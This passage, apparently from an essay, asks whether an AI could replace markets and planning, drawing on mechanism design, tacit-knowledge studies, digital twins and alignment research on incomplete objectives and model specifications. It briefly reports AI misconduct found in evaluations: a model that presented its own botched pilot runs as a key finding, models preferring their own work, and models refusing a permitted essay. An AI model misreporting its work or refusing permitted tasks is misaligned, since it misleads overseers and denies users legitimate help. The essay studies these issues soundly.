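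Accepting a less than optimal allocation does not help in general. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. Some cases are much easier. If the items are substitutes for one another in a precise sense, a price per item is enough. If they are identical, people can get close to the best allocation with very short messages. Units of tin are nearly identical, but flats, bus lines and care rounds are often worth more together.

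Markets also miss the best allocation in the hard cases, because nobody in a market reports a billion prices. An AI might do better, since the theorem covers every conceivable set of preferences and the AI could learn which ones are common. If it knew from past cases that care providers usually want adjoining flats, it could ask a few questions and leave out most of the bundles. It would do worst for people with unusual needs, unless it knew when to ask them more.

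### Why people would lie

A tenant who wants a larger flat can exaggerate her bad back, and a plant manager who wants an easy quota can understate what his machines can make. Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners, but economists have a partial one. They design *incentive compatible* rules, under which each person does best by telling the truth.

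Suppose a seller would accept 40 or more for a van and a buyer would pay up to 60. Under one such rule, each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, the buyer pays the seller's price and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can gain by lying, because a person's own price affects only whether the trade happens, not how much she pays or receives. But the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, so someone else has to provide the remaining 20.

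Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer rule removes this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, when neither can be sure beforehand that the trade is worthwhile. No rule can then guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless it uses an outside subsidy or forces someone to take part. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible rule produces a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the total gain.

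This applies equally to two people haggling and to an AI mediating between them, and a faster computer does not help. The loss shrinks quickly when many people buy and sell the same thing, because each has little influence on the price. A government can also avoid the loss by paying the subsidy or making people take part, so a central authority has options that voluntary traders lack. But if people cannot refuse, some will end up worse off.

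Punishing lies is another approach. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, penalties made exaggeration unprofitable. He notes that this does not prove that other lies, or lies coordinated among several people, would also be unprofitable.

### Watching instead of asking

The theorem assumes that people's values are private, but an AI that watched what people did might not have to ask them what they value. Learning by observation is realistic for many facts about production. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that firms already keep computer records of what they use and make. A database lists every part of an Airbus A340, though no person knows them all. They add that airline booking systems have long centralised the kind of knowledge that Hayek attributed to shippers.

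Records can mislead too, if the people who produce them know how they will be used. Soviet planners tended to raise the next target of any enterprise that beat its current one, so managers took care not to beat it by much. An enterprise's output records could therefore be accurate and still hide how much it was able to produce.

Preferences are harder to observe. A purchase shows what someone chose from the options she had, but not the most she would have paid. Cwik and Engelhardt, who oppose central planning, suggest that wearable devices able to read brain patterns might one day reveal what purchases don't. Without such devices, people who know that an AI is watching can change their behaviour to influence what it infers about them. If next winter's heating allowance depends on this winter's use, a tenant has a reason to use more heating than she needs.

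Watching people in secret would avoid that problem, but it would remove a protection that privacy gives them. If the AI that sells the van learns that the buyer would pay 60, it can ask for 59.99. The trade then never fails, but the buyer gains almost nothing from it. A public AI could divide the gain more fairly, but the city's residents would have to trust the AI, the people who run it and their ability to keep the data safe. Engineers can reduce the risk by adding random noise to the data, which makes it harder to tell who needs a larger flat but does little harm to an estimate of how many people do. So observation can solve part of the honesty problem, but it gives the AI knowledge that it or its owners could use against the people it observes.

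### A central computer that runs on bids

The electricity grids that Pirrong compared to Lange's scheme show what a central computer can do when owners supply the numbers. Suppose a region needs 150 megawatt-hours in the next hour and has three plants, each able to produce 100. Plant A's owner offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, B's at $30 and C's at $60. The grid operator's program takes 100 from A and 50 from B. The price is $30, because one more megawatt-hour would cost that much. This is the shadow price of a linear program, like the value of one more board in the workshop. Where power lines are full, the program sets different prices in different places.

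The messages are short, since every megawatt-hour at a given place and time is the same to buyers. But B's owner may not be honest. If she guesses what C will bid and asks $59, the program still takes 50 megawatt-hours from B, and the price rises to $59. She gains $1,450 and the buyers pay $4,350 more. American operators therefore use monitors who compare bids with estimates of each plant's costs and can replace a bid that looks too high. This works fairly well because outsiders can check the price of fuel and how much of it a plant burns.

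Lumpy choices also arise here. Suppose the bids are honest but it also costs $1,000 to start plant B. Using B is still cheaper than using C, but at a price of $30 its owner would lose the $1,000. At $50 she would break even on 50 megawatt-hours, but she would want to sell 100. No single price would lead her to sell exactly 50 without a loss. Operators usually keep the price close to the cost of the last unit and cover such losses with a separate payment.

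Grids are good evidence that a central program can coordinate separate owners where the product is uniform, the engineering limits are known and costs are easy to check. They are weak evidence about housing or care, where none of these conditions holds. A grid program also has a simple aim, settled in advance, which is to meet demand as cheaply as it safely can.

### One agent or a team

Honesty is less of a problem if all the parts of a system share one aim. Comparing a single AI agent with a team of agents on the same task therefore gives an idea of how splitting the work affects performance when no agent has a reason to lie. Kim and colleagues made such comparisons in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), across 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a question at the same time, a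 team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

The team's structure also affected errors, which multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its team of research agents beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test, but that such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

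Newer models may lose less when they pass work to each other. The tests also favour the single agent by giving it access to all the information it needs from the start. In a city, the driver and the carer hold different pieces of information, which a single AI would first have to get from them.

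## Can AI capture tacit knowledge and replace discovery?

The driver and the carer could not tell a single AI everything it needs, even if they wanted to. Some of their knowledge is tacit, and nobody has yet discovered some of what the city needs to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to pick up tacit knowledge by learning from records of people at work. A bolder claim is that AI could also do without the trials through which markets discover new things. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

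### Learning a skill from records

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known measurement, studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. It compared agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it, and found that the assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

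Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned good agents' habits from transcripts and passed them on to beginners. The good agents didn't have to list those habits, and might not have been able to. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which one agent seldom meets but which come up often enough across a whole company for a model to learn from the pooled experience.

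The study is strong evidence that a model can capture part of a skill. It doesn't show that the model could do the job alone, since people still handled the conversations. The small decline among the best agents may mean that their judgment was sometimes better than the assistant's. A stronger model might close that gap, but it would have as few examples of very rare problems as anyone else.

Driving takes the idea further, because there the machine does the whole job. Polanyi wrote, in a line that Cosmos Institute quotes, that a driver's skill "cannot be replaced by a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar". That is still true now that self-driving cars carry paying passengers, because engineers trained the cars' models on huge amounts of recorded driving, not on theory. So a machine may learn a skill from people who cannot put it into words, and a company can then copy that skill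 into every car it owns. But a car with the skill still needs its own sensors, or a report from someone who has been there, to find out which underpass has flooded tonight.

Some local knowledge leaves traces that an AI can read. Upadhyaya argues in *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier* that older software could use only what somebody had defined in advance, whereas an AI agent that spends long enough in a workplace can learn its unwritten rules. It might notice that everyone's meeting notes follow the same undocumented format, or that a law firm's partners favour certain precedents. Upadhyaya describes products but offers no measurements. The examples also give limited support to the case for a single AI, because the knowledge comes from long exposure to one workplace, and a rival with a better model could not simply reproduce it. A central AI would gain from it only if thousands of firms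 let it pool what their agents had learned.

### Chains that took decisions away from their shops

Headquarters can sometimes do without a manager's tacit knowledge instead of capturing it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that in the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with an expert system, a program that applies rules its makers have written out. It used forecasts of customer traffic to give each shop instructions on when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

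Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its Retail Link system was generating orders for each store automatically. Managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock and how much of it. They did not need to know how a local manager judged her customers, because sales records predicted well enough what those customers would buy.

These are descriptions, not experiments, so they show that central control can survive in competitive retailing, but not how the same shops would have done if their managers had made their own decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That fits their theory, but cheaper bulk buying could also explain it, and that needs no new knowledge of customers.

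Both chains also operated in a market. Their customers could shop elsewhere, and Walmart's buyers negotiated with manufacturers who had other customers. The chains could therefore use prices they did not have to work out themselves, as Mises said of state enterprises in a market economy.

Making every decision in a shop is harder than scheduling its baking. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the shop made no profit and the model made some comically bad choices. They can imagine a future version doing much better, which is reasonable, since the model is now several generations old.

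### Work that has to satisfy an employer

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested more recent models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the same standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in.

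The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgment. In one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts and had to design one in the same style. It produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean and simple one. The model apparently did not learn from the examples what Epoch's designers leave out.

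In November, Epoch published results for newer models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

So present models do not have the judgment of Epoch's staff, but they are catching up quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. The Decoder reports a similar trend on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. In eight months, the share of projects on which the best AI agent did at least as well as a paid professional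 rose from 2.5% to 16.1%. These scores are not good evidence that some human judgment is permanently out of AI's reach.

### Predicting people the AI has not asked

The city's AI would also need to know what particular people want. It could ask them, but asking takes time and gives them a chance to lie. If it could predict their answers instead, it would avoid both problems. (Even perfect predictions would leave it without a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's.)

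In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University and elsewhere tested this with *digital twins*, language models that receive information about a real person and then answer as that person would. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences, thinking skills and background. The questions took almost two and a half hours to answer on average. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job, and their twins answered the same questions.

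Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each question, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people.

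| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. The full set of answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of about 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues found that the twins relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than people do.

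An earlier project built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across the questions each person answered. Suppose almost every tenant cares most about heating, less about quiet and least about a balcony. A model that gives this ranking for everyone will correlate well with each tenant's answers, but it won't show which tenant cares most about quiet. The city's AI needs that information if it has one quiet flat to give out.

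The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking ten people would be roughly as accurate.

A twin cannot predict a person's answers perfectly, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. In an earlier study of the same group, twins reached 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones, so people matched their earlier answers about 82% of the time. Stronger models may close some of the gap between 72% and 82%.

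The twins in these studies had people's answers to work from, but *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave models only people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently help, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce errors. The models did best on people with scores near the middle of the range and often gave moderate answers for people with very high or low scores. GPT-4 could give fairly consistent answers when it received someone's actual personality scores, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in inferring personality from the posts.

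This test used GPT-4 and other old models, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. It also doesn't show what an AI could learn from richer records, such as years of purchases and journeys. But a better model cannot extract an answer that the records do not contain. A resident who has never considered whether she would take a shared van at two in the morning may not form a preference until the city offers her that service.

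### Forecasts and the prices behind them

Prediction markets make it possible to compare an AI directly with a market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents means they think the event has roughly a 70% chance of happening. An AI can forecast the same events, and the outcomes of many events show which forecasts were better.

The significance of a win for the AI depends on whether it could see the market price. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose an event's true chance is 75%. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The market's forecast of 70% would score 0.19 on average. An AI that sees the price and adjusts it to 72% would average 0.1884 and beat the market. But 97% of its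 improvement over the 50% forecast would come from the price alone.

An AI that did as well without seeing the price would be a much stronger candidate to replace the market. Researchers would also have to keep it from reading news stories that report the odds. Even a fair win would show only that the AI could answer questions somebody had already asked. In 1978, nobody outside Sony could have opened a market on Walkman sales, because they did not know the product would exist. A win for the AI would therefore not refute Kirzner's argument that a search cannot cover a gap nobody suspects.

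### The supply argument

The dependence on prices is one case of a wider problem. An AI that learns from prices, texts and choices needs people to go on trading, writing and choosing. If it replaces the process that produces this material, it loses its source. This *supply argument* can hold however much AI has already captured, because it concerns what the AI will learn from later. Cosmos Institute ends its essay with a version of it, that the plan would destroy the system the planner needs to model. Pirrong gives another version, that transactions stop once an AI allocates the goods.

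Some of the best support comes from *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi. They describe a language model as a compressed summary of what people have written. They argue that a model that works well on average does so partly by working less well in rare or new situations, and that it may give no sign when it has reached one. They also describe a government that wants AI to predict unrest but suppresses open dissent. This leaves the model little data on what dissent looks like before it breaks out, and more thorough repression leaves it even less.

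Farrell and Shalizi think that AI can ease Hayek's problem inside an organisation. Papers in a field office in Nebraska may become valuable when someone combines them with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington, and a language model can help make the connection. But somebody in Nebraska still has to do the work that produces those papers.

How quickly old data would become useless depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose an AI knows every cost exactly on the day it takes over, and each cost then drifts by about 10% a year in a random direction. Some changes cancel others, so the typical error after n years is about 10% × √n, which is 20% after four years and 30% after nine. Costs might drift more slowly for bricks and much faster for computer chips. The AI might therefore do well for several years before the damage became obvious.

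But some of the data would keep coming. An AI that assigned flats would still see which tenants asked to move out, and one that answered customers' complaints would still see whether they came back with the same problem. An AI can learn from its own decisions where it can check the results, and it may gather more data than the people who did the work before it.

The evidence most at risk is what people reveal when they decide for themselves and have something to lose. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint that opposes AI planning, gives the example of values that only competitive bidding reveals. Suppose a chair maker bids $900 for a lathe and a toy maker bids $700. The losing bid shows roughly what society gives up when the chair maker gets the lathe. If an AI assigns the lathe, neither bids. The AI could ask what the lathe is worth to them, but each would have a reason to exaggerate.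 The preprint also analyses which of 127 AI firms survived in a market from 2022 to 2024, but those results can't show what an AI could do without a market.

An AI assistant can reduce what people reveal even when it replaces nobody. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese company. Agents with an AI assistant replied faster and took a more active part in the chat, even in later stages when the assistant was no longer in use, while customers contributed less. Perhaps customers had less to explain because the agents understood them sooner, which would be an improvement. But companies also learn about unexpected problems from customers' messages, so the improved service could make future training data worse.

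An AI might protect its source of knowledge by keeping a sample of the old process. For example, it could let one district in ten trade freely and use the prices there to plan for the other nine. This could work for haircuts, whose costs are mostly local, but it would work badly for tin, because the price would depend mainly on how much the AI decided to buy. The supply argument therefore limits how much of the market an AI can replace, but that could still be a large part, especially where results are easy to check and costs change slowly.

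### Experiments and the Walkman

A defender of the single AI can reply that the AI would run its own experiments. The Walkman is a good test of this reply because Sony's surveys had found no demand for it.

According to Cosmos Institute, Morita saw an opportunity for the Walkman because people were carrying big stereos to beaches and playing music while they drove. The essay argues that data on what consumers said they wanted could never have led to the Walkman, because Morita had rethought what a music player was for. That may be true, but consumers' behavior was also data, and it suggested that they wanted music away from home. An AI with enough photographs of beaches might have noticed the stereos. It might also have reached the idea by listing every existing product and asking who would want a smaller one.

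Choosing to make it would have been harder. An AI that trusted the surveys and ranked thousands of ideas by expected sales would have put this one near the bottom. Suppose a single decision-maker has a 10% chance of backing the idea. If ten such firms decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ten copies of the same model would raise the chance much less, since they would tend to agree.

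A single AI could make up for this by reserving part of its budget for ideas it rates badly. Engineers know how to build in this kind of exploration, but the reserve has to be large. If the AI tries only one in a thousand of its unpromising ideas, picked at random, the Walkman has only a one in a thousand chance of being tried.

Customers in the trial would have to buy the music players with money they could have spent on something else. If the AI gave away 5,000 players, it would learn only that people like free ones. To judge whether the product was worth making, it would also need prices for the motors and magnets, or some substitute for those prices.

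The result might also depend on how the AI ran the trial. If people wanted a Walkman partly because they had seen others wearing one, the AI would find less demand by scattering 5,000 of them across a country than by putting all 5,000 in one town. Real customers also take months to form new habits. Digital twins could respond in seconds, but current ones do poorly even on questions about familiar things like news articles and jobs.

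After the trial, the AI would have to interpret the result correctly. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In the November round, Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work. A firm with these habits would lose money to its rivals, but an AI in charge of all the trials would have no rivals, so its designers would need another way to expose its mistakes.

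These faults may not last. Models improve quickly when every attempt ends in a clear success or failure. According to Mantell and Stewart, in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Sales provide a similar score for a new product, though a slower and noisier one. An AI that learned to design good trials could therefore discover a great deal, and current evidence doesn't rule that out.

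But people kept learning from the Walkman after Sony's trial. Cosmos Institute notes that it also affected competitors, component makers and music sales. Each affected business had to work out its own response, using knowledge that Sony did not have. An AI that controlled every factory would have to think of those responses too, or leave other people free to try them.

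## Can a written specification hold human values?

An AI could learn every fact and skill in the city and still pursue the wrong aims. Its makers have to specify its values, and any specification short enough to write will leave things out. How much these omissions matter depends on what a powerful optimizer does to the things left out.

### Goods that nobody listed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this question with a simple model. People value several features of the world, but a robot's objective covers only some of them. The model assumes people always want more of every feature and that the features compete for limited resources. The robot changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as it can get.

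Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an unlisted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise a listed one, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose the city's AI divides 12 units of money among buses, repairs and time for carers to keep residents company. Residents value the result at √b + √r + √c, where b, r and c are the amounts spent on each. An even split gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the highest possible value. But the AI's specification lists only buses and repairs, so it spends 6 on each and nothing on company, and the value to residents falls to 2√6, or about 4.90.

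The loss can take a while to appear. If the city starts by spending 1 on buses, 1 on repairs and 10 on company, the AI does a lot of good at first.

| Buses | Repairs | Company | AI's score | Residents' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

In the last step, the AI's score rises by 0.21 while the residents lose 0.79. A council that judged the AI by its early results would have concluded that the specification was sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated content recommender. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. Optimizing any two of these eventually left people worse off than at the start.

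The size of the loss depends on how bad it is to have none of something. With square roots, the residents still have 4.90. If their value is instead the sum of the logarithms, it can fall without limit, because each tenfold cut in company lowers it by about another 2.3. The paper's second theorem gives general conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad, and an unlisted feature must be able to fall low enough.

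This argument depends heavily on the assumption that goods always compete. A good left out of the specification can survive to the extent that it helps produce one that is included. For example, if residents who enjoy a carer's company are more likely to let her in, an AI that counts completed visits has a reason to keep some of that company.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the AI to change anything its objective leaves out. An AI that improved buses and repairs without changing company could only do good, but its designers would need the list they could not write to know what it must leave unchanged.

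The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At the start of the example, another unit of money adds about 0.41 if it goes to buses and 0.15 if it goes to company, so it makes sense to list buses. Once the split is even, the council should stop the AI or give it a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates like this lead to steady improvement if the AI wastes nothing, does not change the world faster than people can react, and does not prevent them from changing its objective.

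In their model, the person in charge can also see the level of every feature, which the council could not do if its reports covered only buses and repairs.

### The terms nobody writes

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer does not intend to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every circumstance, writing them all down would cost too much, and a court could not verify some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the same reasons apply to the objectives of AI systems, and conclude that mistakes in them are routine and largely unavoidable.

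Yet people do business under incomplete contracts every day, and courts and social norms supply terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, but a worker whose contract mentions only boxes walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel bad.

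Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar help, and will have to consult the laws and norms around them when their objectives don't cover a situation. That would make it hard for one AI to replace evolved institutions, because its specification would depend on those institutions for its missing terms.

The designers could not avoid this by copying the norms into the specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody minds a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make them sicker. An AI would need a way to find out what the people around it would think.

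Contract theory also suggests that adding a goal that matters can make a specification worse. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests miss, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the city's AI may protect the carers' cup of tea better if it gets less credit for each completed visit, even though visits matter and are easy to count.

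Even a perfect statement of someone's aims would leave open whose aims an AI should serve. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes between failures in the stated objective, failures of information, and conflicts over whose interests count. An AI could follow the council's aims exactly and still harm tenants whom the council ignores. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage these conflicts continually because no design will settle them.

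People who write specifications also lack knowledge that others in their own organisations have. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies Hayek's argument to software companies. A developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but consider this a technical detail. Someone else may know which users that delay could harm. Gogoll argues that companies have no equivalent of the price system to combine such knowledge. His argument is theoretical, though it fits earlier studies of why companies fail to act on their ethical principles.

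However, part of the missing knowledge in Gogoll's example is a fact about the software. An AI that had read all the company's code could tell the right person about the delay, but it would not learn from the code how to weigh privacy against speed.

### Would one person's values do?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a well-known argument against trusting AI also counts against copying all of one wise person's values into an AI, even if engineers could avoid the problem of incomplete lists that way.

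Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. Two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases and still lead to very different outcomes when somebody optimizes for them to the extreme. But the argument doesn't establish how small a difference would be safe, and people's values differ too. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of the best experiences endlessly repeated, which Yudkowsky thinks would be worthless.

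Taken strictly, the argument implies that it would be wrong to give control of the future to anyone but oneself, or even to one's later self, who may have changed her mind slightly after reading a book. People's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended, and Leibo and colleagues reject it.

Carlsmith doubts that value is always so fragile, and thinks many people would do far better with the future than an AI that cared only about paperclips. He is troubled by the premise that some agent will have complete power and optimize as hard as it can. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together partly because they can check one another's power. The alignment problem then looks more like a problem of balancing power than one of values. But he warns that a balance of power is not enough, because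 people might have no place in it if many AIs held each other in check but none of them cared about people.

How widely Carlsmith's point applies depends on how people's values differ. In the example of the 12 units, suppose a mayor cares about company half as much as the residents do. An AI that served her perfectly would spend 5.33 on buses, 5.33 on repairs and 1.33 on company. The residents' value would be 5.77, which is 4% below the best possible, compared with 18% below if company were left out. So if people care about the same things but weigh them differently, one decent person's values might serve the others tolerably well. But people who care about something the mayor gives no weight, such as a sacred vase, would lose it.

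The mayor's task might be harder in reality than in the example, which fixes the three goods in advance. A powerful AI would find options that nobody had considered, and two people who agreed about buses might disagree completely about those options.

One of Carlsmith's readers objected that if powerful newcomers with different values were always a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer reduces their share of power. Few people believe that, so the reader thinks the argument needs revising. The objection seems right about neighbours who live under the same laws and trade with each other, but it is less reassuring about a newcomer who could take control of everything.

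### Testing a specification

AI companies already write specifications for their models, though these are more modest than a list of everything people value. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. The models follow a chain of command. A few hard rules apply to everyone, and within them developers and users can give instructions and change many of the defaults. This leaves most of the aims to the people using the model, but the model still has to resolve conflicts between principles.

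Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set one value in a pair against the other. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and in more than 70,000 cases most of the models diverged substantially.

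Three of the twelve models, one of them OpenAI's, then judged whether the answers from all five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the answers were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all fail, the fault probably lies in the Model Spec.

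They found contradictions that support this. When a user asked for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions, but helping broke the safety rules. In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though OpenAI had told them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and had given the example of helping with a tobacco company's business plan without moralising.

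Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. When a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted a model's answer because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because it left out two well-established theories. Some answers also complied equally well but differed in quality. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others just refused, but the judges passed them all.

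These figures do not show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction, because the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. Even so, all five models passed in 76% of a random sample. The judges were language models and may have made mistakes, though Zhang and colleagues checked the cases they report and attributed most disagreements to differences of interpretation. OpenAI has since revised its Spec.

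Human judges disagree about statutes too, but a higher court can settle the matter for later cases. OpenAI makes the same comparison, writing that a constitution cannot anticipate every case and that governments also need rulings and clarifications. The stress test is good evidence that a long and careful specification has gaps and contradictions, but weaker evidence that people cannot repair them one at a time if somebody keeps finding them and has the authority to act.

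### Judgment where the rules run out

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. It wants models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's control over their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, a requirement close to the implied terms in a worker's contract.

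Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, relies on judgment even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's continued use of principles and rules of action. He likes OpenAI's five values but notes that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

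One risk of relying on a model's judgment is that it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as OpenAI warns in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but the decision is hers. OpenAI therefore does not want models to act on their own predictions of what people would want after reflection, as an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition would. Leaving the decision to the user works well for an email, but it gives less guidance to a city's AI that has to choose between buses and care visits, because there is no single user to leave the decision to.

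Judgment also has to come from training. Nobody can tell from a company's published list of five values how a model will weigh them in a new situation. OpenAI admits that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

Anthropic's evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved a model's test score but not its results on separate audits. This suggests models can learn something more general from reasons than from a list of correct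 responses.

In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training may carry over well even if most do not. But an AI running a city would constantly meet situations unlike those in its training, and nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which lessons will carry over to them.

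### Do models flatten differences?

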